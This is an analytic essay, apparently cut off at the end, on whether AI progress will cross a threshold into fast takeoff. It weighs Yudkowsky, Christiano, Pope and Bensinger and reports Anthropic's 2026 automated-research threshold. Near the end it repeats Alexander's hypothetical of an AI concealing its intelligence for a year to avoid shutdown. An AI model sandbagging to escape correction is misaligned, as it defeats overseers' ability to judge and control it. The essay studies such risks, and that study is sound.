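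A reader of Ngo's post objected that skills differ in difficulty, so hominids could have crossed the threshold for catching fish long before the one for building houses. The total number of skills they passed on might therefore have risen smoothly. Ngo agreed that his argument was not conclusive. It still shows how a gradual improvement in copying could have suddenly changed what hominids accumulated, without any sudden change in their brains.

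An observer trying to predict the step from apes to humans would have done better to measure how much knowledge each generation passed on compared with how much it had received. Brain size would have been the wrong quantity to extrapolate, just as the neutron level was in Fermi's pile. But even the better measure would have looked unpromising for more than a million years, while hominids made much the same kind of handaxe.

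### Did humans make a gain that AI cannot repeat?

Hanson accepts the cultural explanation but draws the opposite conclusion from Yudkowsky's. If our ancestors gained so much because they started to accumulate knowledge, that gain was available only once. AIs will join a civilisation that has long been accumulating knowledge, and accumulating it somewhat faster is a much smaller change than starting to accumulate it.

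In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky treats the step from apes to humans partly as a problem of dividing credit among causes. The more of the moon landing one attributes to large populations and writing, the less one can attribute to better brains. But these causes depend on each other. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably never understand linear algebra. Humans may also have barely crossed the communication threshold, since they cannot transfer complete skills to one another or make thousands of copies of Einstein who share their thoughts, as AIs perhaps could.

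Yudkowsky then gives his opponents a better version of their argument. Going from no sharing of knowledge to 1% of perfect sharing might bring a larger gain than going from 1% to 99%. Then a thousand individuals who share 1% could outdo a hundred million who share nothing, but a thousand who share perfectly might still lose to a hundred million who share 1%. Yudkowsky objects by asking why, if most of the benefit came at the very beginning, the printing press seems to have brought larger returns than speech or writing did.

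Others propose that humans crossed a threshold of generality and can, in principle, think about anything that anyone can think about. Yudkowsky finds this much less convincing, since many people try to understand linear algebra and fail. Given enough time, these people could simulate a cleverer mind by following instructions with pencil and paper, but they still wouldn't understand the algebra themselves.

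He was willing to believe that hominids had crossed thresholds. He was less willing to believe that a species as young as ours was already 99% of the way over one, rather than 10% or 0.03%, and he was extremely sceptical that all the big thresholds were in the past. He also acknowledged that raw growth records can hardly confirm or refute a claim that some gain was available only once.

The same limitation applies to the claim that another such gain lies ahead. Yudkowsky's best reasons for expecting one are that humans can't expand onto new hardware, rewrite their own source code or carry out very long chains of reasoning without errors. These are good reasons to expect large gains from AI, but they come from comparing humans with computers and don't depend on the step from apes to humans.

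### What was evolution selecting for?

Christiano (2018) explains the abruptness differently, arguing in *Takeoff speeds* that chimpanzees are nearly useless at human tasks because evolution selected them for reproductive success rather than usefulness. Abilities that evolution isn't selecting for can change very quickly as a by-product. AI developers do select for usefulness at every step, so it should improve much more smoothly. If generality helps a lot, developers will accept higher costs or lower speed to get it early, in systems that are still weak in other ways.

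He also argued that this explanation limits how much the human case should raise anyone's confidence in a threshold. Suppose someone thinks evolution had a probability q of producing such a gap even if intelligence has no threshold. The probability of the gap if there is a threshold can't exceed 1, so seeing the gap multiplies the odds of a threshold by at most 1/q. The human case is therefore strong evidence only for those who find Christiano's explanation unlikely. Someone who starts at even odds can go no higher than 67% if q is 50%, or 91% if q is 10%.

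Yudkowsky does find this explanation unlikely, and complains in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) that theories invented to excuse the few contrary data points often don't deserve a high prior probability. He grants that AI's generality should follow a somewhat different curve if developers are aiming for it, but he thinks the human case still shows something about which designs are possible. Evolution can add only a limited number of genes in a few million years, yet those additions turned an animal much like a chimpanzee into one that could handle a vast range of new problems at once. Brains that had evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals could also design nuclear plants. A small change in design can therefore bring a large gain in generality, whatever the selection was for, and AI developers might run into such a change too.

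This is a good argument that such designs exist, but a weaker one about which designs developers will find first. Christiano's case depends on there being many useful designs along the way. Yudkowsky himself accepted that some cognitive technologies might take a more gradual path. He thought gradient descent, which trains neural networks through a very large number of small corrections, was more gradual than evolution.

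Ngo, an AI researcher, examined the reply by asking whether there were simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AIs. He gave a 50% chance of yes to the first question and 30% to the second. A reader pointed out that if Christiano needs both answers to be yes, Ngo should think there is about an 85% chance that Christiano is wrong. Ngo replied that an argument at that level of detail leaves out most of what matters, and that he had moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff.

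On the first question, Ngo considered three explanations for why chimpanzees lack advanced culture. He gave 45% to the one that best fits Christiano's view, that evolution missed an opportunity because language is useless to a lone speaker and selection acts mainly on individuals. He gave 40% to culture becoming useful only once a species is already good at other things, such as copying accurately. He gave the remaining 15% to cultural skills being too complex to evolve without a lot of other mental equipment. If either of the last two is right, AI might also improve abruptly once the prerequisites were in place, even if developers had been aiming for usefulness all along.

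On the second question, Ngo recalled that AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised early versions in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. He also noted that developers of modern AI choose a training objective and leave most of the design to the optimiser. They may have to train on whatever is easy to measure and hope that broader skills follow. They would then be selecting for usefulness only indirectly, much as evolution did.

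Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that Ngo had misread the argument, and that Christiano's point was about what evolution selected for, not how cleverly it searched. Shah compared it to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra to understand relativity and learns it unusually fast because of their physics background. A graph of the student's skill would show a sudden jump in algebra but not in physics. It would be odd to call the late start an oversight, because the student was never trying to learn algebra. Shah would expect gradual progress even if people searched as blindly as evolution, as long as they kept judging AIs by how useful they were.

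Ngo thought the two descriptions were equivalent, since culture eventually improved fitness a great deal and evolution had not selected for that later benefit in advance. To find the underlying disagreement, he imagined breeding monkeys by always choosing those that seemed to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected their progress to be much more continuous than ours was, at least if the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo was slightly inclined to disagree.

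Shah seems right about what Christiano meant. But if so, the argument covers only the abilities that developers select for and can measure. If developers test their models on AI research and train them to be good at it, that ability should improve visibly and step by step. If it came as a by-product of training on something else, it could jump, as the physics student's algebra did.

Christiano's side can also appeal to the history of technology. AI Impacts concludes in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that none of the arguments for a large jump is strong enough to raise the probability of one above the extremely low base rate for technologies in general, though it considers the question open. Ngo doubts that the base rate applies, because engineers understand most technologies in much more detail than anyone understands a neural network, and because few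 other fields depend so directly on a resource that becomes exponentially cheaper.

### Models that start with human culture

Unlike early hominids, AI models trained on human text begin with much of what human culture has accumulated. MIRI concedes that the dawn of language and the dawn of science may not correspond to thresholds for AI, because AIs had some knowledge of both from the start. It suggests that humans may have crossed a threshold only when several abilities were all good enough. In that case, AIs could already have most of these abilities and still jump in capability when the last one becomes good enough.

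In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope goes much further. A "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when AI suddenly becomes much more general and the methods that kept it aligned with human wishes stop working. Pope argues that humans went through something like this for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Animals learn throughout their lives, but almost everything they have learned is lost when they die, and the species improves only through slight changes in its genes. A brain that makes two updates per second makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation. If culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it still advances about 100,000 times as fast as the genes do. Brains could therefore improve smoothly for millions of years with little visible effect, until culture began to preserve some of what they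 learned.

In the nuclear pile analogy, Pope is describing a shorter generation time. At twenty years per generation, the mutation in Yudkowsky's example takes 17,500 years to spread through the population, whereas one person can teach another a useful technique in an afternoon. Progress became much faster because a fast feedback loop took over from a slow one.

Pope sees no comparable waste in AI development. Developers spend most of their computing power on a single large training run, rather than training billions of small models and throwing away what each has learned. They do train each new model from scratch, but it uses so much more computing than the last one that saving the earlier work would make little difference. For example, if each model used ten times as much computing as its predecessor, all the previous models together would add only about 11% to the newest one's total.

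He does not rule out a fast takeoff, which he says could happen if AIs contribute to AI research or gather and refine their own training data. He claims that people should judge these possibilities from evidence about AI, and that human evolution adds nothing to that evidence.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks these two mechanisms closely resemble human culture. In Mowshowitz (2023), *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he compares AIs that do AI research to humans who work out how to teach other humans, and AIs that prepare training data to parents who pass on a culture. If AIs could suddenly do the work of human researchers, in many copies and at computer speed, he sees no reason why progress would not accelerate by orders of magnitude. He also argues that if human abilities had grown steadily over millions of years, people would surely have taken that as evidence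 that AI will progress gradually, so the leap that did happen must be some evidence against gradual progress.

Pope replied that, given how much learning evolution was wasting, a leap was almost certain whether or not intelligence generally tends to improve suddenly. He argued that the leap was therefore equally likely under both hypotheses and isn't evidence for either. He added that the leap could have depended on other conditions without changing his conclusion, as long as a large store of unused resources was one of them.

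This reasoning is valid, but it requires high confidence in the explanation. Another critic pointed out under Pope's original post that many animals learn from their parents, yet no other species has built a civilisation. According to a further comment, the important difference may be whether each generation passes on more than the one before. If so, some additional change must have pushed humans past that point, and nobody knows whether it was language, larger groups, better copying or something else. Until someone does, we can't assume that the two hypotheses predict the leap equally well. The human case is still evidence that intelligence can have thresholds, but it is weaker evidence than the size of the gap suggests.

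There may also be more waste in AI than Pope allows. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out in 2023 that mathematicians locked in a building for a month will come out knowing more mathematics, whereas the language models of the time had no comparable way to keep improving by thinking. He thought a reliable method for this could lead to a fast takeoff, and cited AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at board games within days by playing against itself. MIRI likewise suggests that AIs may be held back by weak long-term memory and continuous learning, which never held humans back. Another commenter, replying to Byrnes, saw no particular reason to expect this kind of learning to arrive more suddenly than other advances. Crude versions already existed, and developers could improve them step by step. People could then measure how much each new model retained and built on.

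## Which threshold do proponents mean?

People who expect a fast takeoff have had at least four thresholds in mind:

1. The criticality threshold, where k passes 1. AI has crossed it if progress would carry on without tailing off after people stopped contributing.
2. Human-level automation of AI research. AI has crossed it if a company could hand over the work of all its researchers, at a similar cost, without slowing down.
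3. Whatever humans have and chimpanzees lack. Nobody knows what that is, so people can only look for its effects, such as discoveries that keep building on earlier ones.
4. The ability to do science in general. AI has crossed it if it can match a productive human scientist across the hard sciences.

The criticality threshold is a property of a feedback loop, including the computers and any people still involved, while the other three thresholds are abilities of an AI. Proponents usually expect one of these abilities to push k above 1, or to make AI enormously more powerful even without self-improvement. AI could pass one threshold without passing another, so steady progress past any of them is direct evidence only about that threshold.

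Recursive self-improvement can happen on either side of the criticality threshold, so the term doesn't identify which threshold proponents mean. In a pile with a k of 0.5, for example, neutrons produce more neutrons, but every chain dies out. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing most of it. In *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, an online discussion from 2026, one participant notes that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, writes most of the code used to improve it. Some people already count this as partial recursive self-improvement. The participant asks how small the human role must be for it to count fully, and there is no agreed answer.

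### Between a compiler and a fast von Neumann

Yudkowsky tried to narrow down the criticality threshold in his 2013 report. Good had imagined a machine that far surpassed humans at every intellectual activity. Yudkowsky thought such a machine would be far more capable than it needed to be to start an intelligence explosion. An AI that was very good at computer science, for instance, might start one even if it was poor at manipulating people.

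Yudkowsky's lower limit is an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run more efficiently. Running one repeatedly on its own code doesn't start an explosion. Perhaps no AI below human level could start one by improving itself either. He compares this possibility to mice trying to modify mice, who would struggle to do better than chance. Human computer scientists would then have to keep improving the AI themselves until it could do computer science about as well as they could. In that case, k could not pass 1 until AI could do AI research at close to human level.

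Yudkowsky's upper limit for the threshold is a "fast parallel von Neumann", an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann that explores computer science more deeply and broadly than any previous AI designers. He argues that if this AI couldn't build something better than itself, humans couldn't either. He therefore expects an explosion to have begun by then, if one is possible at all. That condition matters because building one better AI doesn't show that improvements will continue.

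Yudkowsky saw reasons to think the threshold might be well below this limit. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight or understanding, though by one estimate it took between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms. Human engineers understand far more and try far fewer designs. An AI could fall between the two, making less intelligent improvements than a computer scientist but many more of them. It could also use each improvement immediately to find the next, whereas natural selection never used the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to choose mutations.

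His median guess was that an intelligence explosion needs much more than an improved optimizing compiler and significantly less than a fast, parallel John von Neumann. He admitted that he based this mostly on ignorance. The range seemed wide to him, so he thought the threshold was unlikely to be exactly at either end.

In the same passage, Yudkowsky treats early progress as evidence. Developers keep building AIs that search more possibilities than any equally intelligent predecessor, or that are more intelligent than any predecessor that searched as many. None of these advances had set off an explosion, so he put the probability that the next one would do so at much less than 50%. He cited Laplace's rule of succession, which gives

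probability of an explosion at the next advance = 1 / (n + 2)

after n advances without one. If n is 10, the probability is about 8%. Yudkowsky added that the chance of an explosion at some advance over the coming decades was much higher. On the assumptions behind Laplace's rule, the chance of at least one in the next ten advances would be 48%.

Laplace's rule applies when we have no idea which trials are likelier to succeed. After 56 uneventful layers of Chicago Pile-1, it would have put the probability that the 57th would reach criticality at 1 in 58. Anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's upper limit knows a little more, because each uneventful step leaves fewer places where the threshold could be.

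Suppose someone is 80% sure that there is a threshold somewhere below a fast parallel von Neumann, divides the distance to that level into ten steps, and thinks the threshold is equally likely to be at each step. The first step has an 8% chance of crossing it. After five uneventful steps, this person should be only 67% sure that there is a threshold, but the chance that the next step crosses it has risen to 13%. After nine, both figures are 29%. So a series of uneventful steps can make a takeoff less likely overall but more likely to happen at the next step.

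AI in December 2026 is clearly beyond Yudkowsky's lower limit. It's harder to say how close it is to the upper one. Current models can do mathematics that would have impressed von Neumann, but the upper limit also requires them to be better at designing AI than any human team has been.

### What counts as automating AI research?

Anthropic has a written threshold for automated research and development. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress, so that AI improves as much in one year as it would have in two at the earlier rate.

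It must also be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automation and not just from extra staff or computers. The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling researchers' productivity.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a financial filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its general pace of progress and its expectations for future models, not on anything its current models had done. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although it was uncertain. Zinner points out that these judgements could both be right, because one was about a single model and the other about where Anthropic's research was heading. Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing all the company's researchers. METR (2026),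 which evaluated the model before its release, was also uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

Anthropic considers its threshold met under the doubling test, but its newest model has not met the replacement test. AI already contributes a lot to the research, but it has not reached human-level automation, in the sense of doing all the researchers' work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely thanks to AI.

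Neither test shows whether k has passed 1. If AI feedback alone had doubled the pace, k would be 0.5 by the formula for a subcritical pile, and progress would eventually stop without people. k might be below 1 even if AI replaced every researcher, because each improvement could be so much harder to find than the last that progress slowed down. Yudkowsky's AI that makes many unintelligent improvements could also push k above 1 before it matched human researchers.

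### Whichever threshold comes first

Before deep learning succeeded, Yudkowsky's leading guess was that the first very powerful AI would be a "seed AI", a small and well-understood program that could take over the work of improving itself. Developers instead built large neural networks whose workings nobody understands well. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), Soares and Bensinger wrote that the main change in their expectations was that people might "fumble their way" to an AI with extraordinary abilities before it had improved itself much. If its mind was complicated and messy enough, the AI might work out how to build dangerous nanotechnology before it worked out how to improve its own design.

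In the discussion below the post, Christiano said that MIRI's view seemed to depend on k passing 1. Soares replied that the threshold that mattered was whichever came first. It might be the one that humans crossed and chimpanzees didn't, the one for recursive self-improvement, or, perhaps more realistically, one that nobody had foreseen. He thought self-improvement might have the lowest threshold in an AI with a particularly clean design, but developers didn't seem to be heading for such designs. He still expected self-modification to play some part. He guessed that he, Yudkowsky or both had earlier conflated the self-improvement threshold with other critical thresholds.

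Brains did not redesign themselves as apes evolved into humans, so that transition is at most evidence that an ability can have large effects once it is good enough, not that k will pass 1. If AI crosses a threshold like the one between chimpanzees and humans first, it could leap ahead while people are still doing most AI research. The argument that progress will follow different laws once AI drives it would not apply to that leap.

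The post's account of MIRI's earlier views is also open to question. Soares and Bensinger present recursive self-improvement mainly as a conservative argument against people who thought AI could never greatly exceed human ability. One reader objected that MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had planned to build a seed AI itself. Self-improvement was therefore central to its picture of the future, not just a way to win an argument. The reader seems right that the emphasis has shifted, though people should change their minds when the technology turns out differently than they expected.

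Today's AI models use grammatical language, write programs and prove theorems, none of which a chimpanzee can do. If any one of these abilities had been the threshold between chimpanzees and humans, AI would have crossed it without a takeoff. Proponents can reply that AI learned these skills from human text and still lacks the underlying ability that enabled humans to develop them. MIRI suggests that any of a dozen factors could be what AI lacks.

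Rob Bensinger, Soares's co-author and colleague at MIRI, has offered a way to recognise the ability without knowing what it is. He thinks a million chimpanzees with billions of years to build a superintelligence would fail unless they evolved in the meantime, while the best human scientists would eventually succeed. An AI would have crossed a similar threshold if it would eventually build a superintelligence given enough time, data and equipment. That test would take too long to run, but developers could try a shorter version by leaving a group of AIs to do research for several months without help. The AIs would have the ability that chimpanzees lack if their discoveries kept building on one another, but not if their work soon stalled.

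### Can AI do science in general?

In the 2022 discussion, Bensinger gave his own reasons for expecting a threshold. He pointed out that science often involves moments when many ideas suddenly fit together, that founding a new field is a more abrupt change than improving an old one, and that one discovery can open the way to several others. Humans could also do astrophysics, biochemistry and economics with the same brains, without evolving separate mental equipment for each, and these fields appeared within a few decades or centuries of one another. Bensinger therefore expected AI to acquire the ability to do all the sciences at roughly the same time. It might then cross many smaller thresholds at once, with an enormous combined effect even if none of them would have mattered much alone.

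The breadth of human ability is good evidence that the sciences draw on much the same mental abilities, but weaker evidence that the ability to do them will arrive suddenly. An AI could improve at astrophysics and biochemistry together over many years, from poor to mediocre to good. The historical timing is also weak evidence for a sudden arrival, because the fields appeared close together after changes in what people knew and how they worked, while their brains stayed much the same.

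Bensinger named his threshold "STEM-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence at the level of science, technology, engineering and mathematics) in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He expected such an AI to vastly outperform humans immediately or very soon. One of his examples was Go, where AI went from losing to the weakest professionals to being unbeatable within a year, although he noted that this case isn't representative. He also argued that speed, mathematical ability, and the capacity to run on more hardware could each be enough to take AI past human scientists.

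That argument assumes scientific ability has a single level, but an AI can be far better than humans at some parts of research and worse at others. The weak parts can hold back the whole. A scientist who calculates a thousand times faster but can't tell which questions are worth asking won't make a thousand times as many discoveries. How long these weaknesses will last is an empirical question.

The answer also depends on what counts as the threshold. Bensinger's *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, a more formal statement of his premises, defines STEM-level AGI as AI with "the basic mental machinery" to reason about all the hard sciences as well as humans do. A reader complained that this was ambiguous, asking which humans he meant and whether the AI had to be able to carry out experiments.

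Bensinger answered that the AI should be at least as productive as a scientist who makes a variety of original contributions to a hard science, perhaps someone in the top 5% of Americans with doctorates in these subjects. It would have to design experiments, operate equipment and come up with important new ideas that turned out to be true. He conceded that he didn't know what mental machinery this required. From his overall impression of its output, he judged that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, lacked some of it.

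AI has come closest in mathematics. In February 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their AI models solve ten research-level questions. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that nobody, human or AI, had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. But an unreleased version of Claude had made the first major advance by an AI on the distribution of primes. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

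A proof is either complete or it isn't, so even a mathematician who improves gradually will go from having no proof to having one in a single day. Success on a famous problem is therefore a poor measure of how quickly ability is growing, just as we can infer little about how quickly people stacked a pile's bricks from the day it went critical. Claude went from no progress to a proof in about three months, but the earlier results suggest that its success followed a very rapid series of advances rather than a single jump.

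Arguably, AI has now crossed the threshold for general scientific ability without a jump. The proof is far beyond the ability of almost any scientist, and it came from a family of general-purpose models. In early 2021 Soares wrote that theorem proving, if actually good, would be "a hair's breadth away from full AGI". AI has since become very good at it, yet still seems unable to take over all the work of AI researchers. Either Soares was wrong about how close good theorem proving is to full AGI, or AI is about to reach full AGI.

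But Bensinger's more precise definition requires much more than proofs, including laboratory work and original ideas about the physical world. Even in mathematics, AI had more left to do before the November proof. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying in the summer of 2026 that the company's Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics". Alpöge also guided Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis for much of the way. If the threshold is matching good scientists across all their work, AI has probably not crossed it yet.

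We can roughly test for a threshold defined by scientific output, but not for one defined by mental machinery, because nobody knows what machinery to look for. AI reached the frontier of mathematics before it could do the full range of laboratory science, which is some evidence against the idea that scientific ability arrives all at once. This evidence is modest because Bensinger was mainly comparing sciences that study the physical world, and AI might still master those together.

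Even if AI clearly crossed the threshold, it would take time to tell how fast takeoff was. Bensinger thought that within a few years of the first STEM-level AGI, people could have systems powerful enough to prevent anyone else's AI from destroying the world, so a few months without a takeoff after that first AGI would not refute his view.

### Could anything refute the claim?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that can accommodate any observation. They mainly criticize the claim that AIs will have alien motives. They argue that a theory with predictions about future superintelligent AIs, but none about earlier systems, is "functionally unfalsifiable". They would accept predictions about superintelligence without evidence from one, as long as the predictions follow from a theory that evidence supports. The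 same standard is reasonable for a theory of thresholds.

They also question the sharp line that Yudkowsky and Soares draw between a time "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone, and a time "after", when it could. They point out that most technologies develop gradually, and that an agent can have great power without being able to take over the world. Their example is Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not conquer humanity. If AIs spend long enough in this intermediate range, people can observe problems and correct them.

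Even an AI that grew more powerful very slowly would have to cross the line at some point, so crossing it doesn't require a jump. But the objection matters for takeoff speed. A fast takeoff would leave little time in the intermediate range, and anyone who relies on a fast takeoff has to give a reason to expect one.

The charge of unfalsifiability is strongest against Soares's list of thresholds. Someone who gave each of the four thresholds an independent 50% chance of setting off a fast takeoff would be 94% sure that at least one would do it. If AI then passed two of them without a fast takeoff, this person should be only 75% sure. But if the list also includes thresholds that nobody can foresee, this person can always shift more confidence to those, and never has to become less sure, however long progress stays steady. Yudkowsky's range from 2013 doesn't have this problem, because it has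 an upper limit. He would have been wrong if AI greatly exceeded a fast parallel von Neumann at computer science and no explosion followed.

MIRI replies, in effect, that this ignorance is its point, because people are "flying blind" about where the thresholds are. That is a fair claim about their location and a good reason for caution. Fermi's team also had good evidence that a threshold existed before they knew exactly where it was.

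The people closest to the data have some of the same difficulty. According to Zinner, Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own research until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. Outsiders see even less of the data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) could conclude only that the company's July models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold.

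Yet not knowing where the threshold is can't be evidence that it exists. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the gap between apes and humans or a measurement of how much AI feeds back into AI research. Not knowing the location also doesn't imply that every outcome is equally compatible with the theory. Soares complained that critics announce failed predictions without first asking what he would have predicted, and he invited them to ask. He also admitted that he found it hard to make open-ended predictions about what the field would achieve in the near term, and much easier to predict the results of particular experiments.

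Bensinger's version is easier to prove wrong. He thinks that if AI reaches the level of human scientists, it is unlikely to stay near that level long enough for society to adapt. He would be wrong if AI could do the full range of scientific work, including the experiments, but was still only about as productive as good human scientists a decade later.

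## Why do critics say that progress before the threshold is informative?

Christiano agrees that AI will one day drive its own progress and that runaway growth will follow, but he thinks progress before that point is still informative. In his view, improving AI is one of the many jobs that AI is gradually learning to do, so people can measure how fast it is getting better at that job.

In *Takeoff speeds* (February 2018), Christiano argued that AIs will be mediocre at improving themselves before any of them is great at it. AIs that speed up AI research slightly will come first, then ones that speed it up considerably, then ones that speed it up enormously. Each would add to an acceleration that has already begun.

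The gradual takeoff Christiano expects would still be very quick by ordinary standards. World output now takes about 25 years to double, and his test for a gradual takeoff requires only that a four-year doubling come before the first one-year doubling. He also gives fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

A comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example. Suppose AI can replace people at any task, so that total output is AI's output plus people's, and AI's output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as people to producing three times as much. Four years before that year began, AI was producing about 1% as much as people. With a little ordinary growth in human output, the total doubles over those four years, so this counts as gradual by Christiano's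 test, even though AI goes from producing almost nothing to producing most of the total in five years.

### When AI overtakes its developers

In the 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano considered what might happen after AI doubles the productivity of the whole research effort, people and AIs together. He suggested that the next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to only a year, though something would presumably slow the process before then. So Christiano can accept a takeoff that lasts about a year from the first doubling. He thinks a takeoff that begins without that doubling, and is over in days, is much less likely.

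Christiano's main argument is about when AI would take over AI research from people. Suppose human researchers double AI's ability every year. An AI that would need ten years to do this alone adds little to their efforts, but one that would need a year contributes as much as they do. He asks why AI should overtake people only when it can double its ability in ten seconds, rather than when it needs about a year. If AI improves gradually at AI research, it will pass the one-year mark long before the ten-second mark. The pace of human-driven progress is therefore a rough guide to how fast AI-driven progress will be when it begins.

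Critics reply that even if progress obeys different laws before and after the threshold, the speeds have to match at the point where one period takes over from the other. Christiano thinks human culture likewise overtook biological evolution once culture had become about as fast. Yudkowsky doubted that the comparison meant anything, and asked when in hominid history intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution.

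The argument predicts only the speed at the handover, not the speed a few years later. It also holds only if AI takes a while to pass through the intermediate speeds. If AI went from needing ten years to needing ten seconds over a single weekend, it would still pass the one-year mark on the way, but nobody would have time to learn anything from it.

In 2022 Christiano went further and denied that the criticality threshold matters much. He thought people could build even very weak AIs with k above 1, and that the important factor is how long each improvement takes. For example, if k is 1.1 and one trip around the loop takes a year, an AI working alone needs about seven years to double its ability. Nobody would notice the AI's contribution if human researchers were meanwhile doubling that ability every year. On this view, AI could cross the criticality threshold long before takeoff. If the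 pace of research doubled, that wouldn't show that k was 0.5, since the doubling could also be an early stage of a slow supercritical process.

Alexander had a similar difficulty with the comparison to a pile. Piles lose neutrons, but he saw nothing equivalent in AI, so he thought any AI that can consistently improve its intelligence is "critical" in some sense. He imagined Elon Musk becoming immortal, replacing his brain with an equally capable computer that he could edit, and shutting himself away to work on it. Musk would probably become superintelligent eventually. But if his first breakthrough took a year and raised his IQ by one point, the second might take longer, because he had already found the easiest improvement, or less time, because he was slightly smarter.

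The growing difficulty of finding improvements is partly like neutron loss in a pile. If difficulty grows faster than ability, progress slows but never quite stops. So the threshold may not be as meaningless as Alexander suggests, but his example supports Christiano's point that we can infer little about speed from crossing it.

### How much warning would partial automation give?

Suppose AI does a share f of the work of AI research, taking almost no time and costing almost nothing, while people do the rest exactly as before. Research then runs

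1 / (1 − f)

times as fast. If AI does 50% of the work, research goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. The formula looks like the one for a subcritical pile, but f is a share of the work, whereas k is the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible.

Gradualists expect plenty of warning, because research has to speed up twofold and then tenfold before it speeds up a hundredfold, and a tenfold speedup would be hard to miss.

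Threshold proponents can point out that most of the speedup happens in the last few percent of f. Suppose f rises by one percentage point a month. Research takes 50 months to reach double speed and 90 months to reach ten times its original speed. It then takes only nine more months to reach a hundred times, and less than one further month to reach a thousand times. The same amount of research gets done during each tenfold increase, about 19 years' worth at the original pace.

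Both sides are right about this example because they are looking at different quantities. Extrapolating the speed of research from the first 50 months would badly underestimate its later speed. But the share of work that still needed people would fall in a straight line towards zero, as the inverse of the neutron count did when Fermi's team plotted it.

The explosive ending also depends on the assumption that AI's share of the work takes no time. If AI does a fraction f of the work s times as fast as people, research runs 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. The table compares three cases.

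| Share of the work AI does | AI takes no time | AI is 1,000 times as fast as people | AI is 20 times as fast as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 9.9 | 6.9 |
| 99% | 100 | 91 | 17 |
| 100% | no limit | 1,000 | 20 |

If AI is 20 times as fast as people, automating the last 1% of the work speeds research up by only about a fifth. If AI is 1,000 times as fast, automating that last 1% speeds research up elevenfold. So whether there is a jump at the end depends on how much faster than people AI is by the time it can do everything. AI can think quickly, but experiments take time to run on computers, which is a reason to expect the smaller speedup.

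Christiano expected that by the time people dropped out of a process altogether, they would be improving its output only modestly, not holding it back. Yudkowsky replied that this wasn't how cars replaced horses or how computers overtook people at Go. Alexander sided with Christiano. He imagined human labour falling to a thousandth of an hour per breakthrough before it reached zero, so removing the last of it would make little difference. This is true as long as AI's part of the work takes much longer than that thousandth of an hour, or 3.6 seconds.

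People's share of the work might also change. Kwa points out in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. If AI did 90% of the work but the remaining 10% took people twice as long, research would run five times as fast instead of ten.

AI's contribution to research in 2026 has made it very hard to argue that only a fully general AI could do a large part of groundbreaking research, and that partial automation is therefore impossible. Alexander thought this argument was wrong even in 2022, because there are probably laboratories where interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for some problems.

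Even a real warning might not last long. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives a probability of about 15% that going from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do all of them will take less than a year, and about 60% that it will take less than five years, without assuming any sudden jumps. AIs might also conceal their progress. In one of Alexander's examples, an AI's IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and the AI needs an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon. If it expects people to shut it down once they realise how capable it is, its best plan is to seem less intelligent for a year. People would then see a slowdown just before the takeoff.

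### An engine with a missing part

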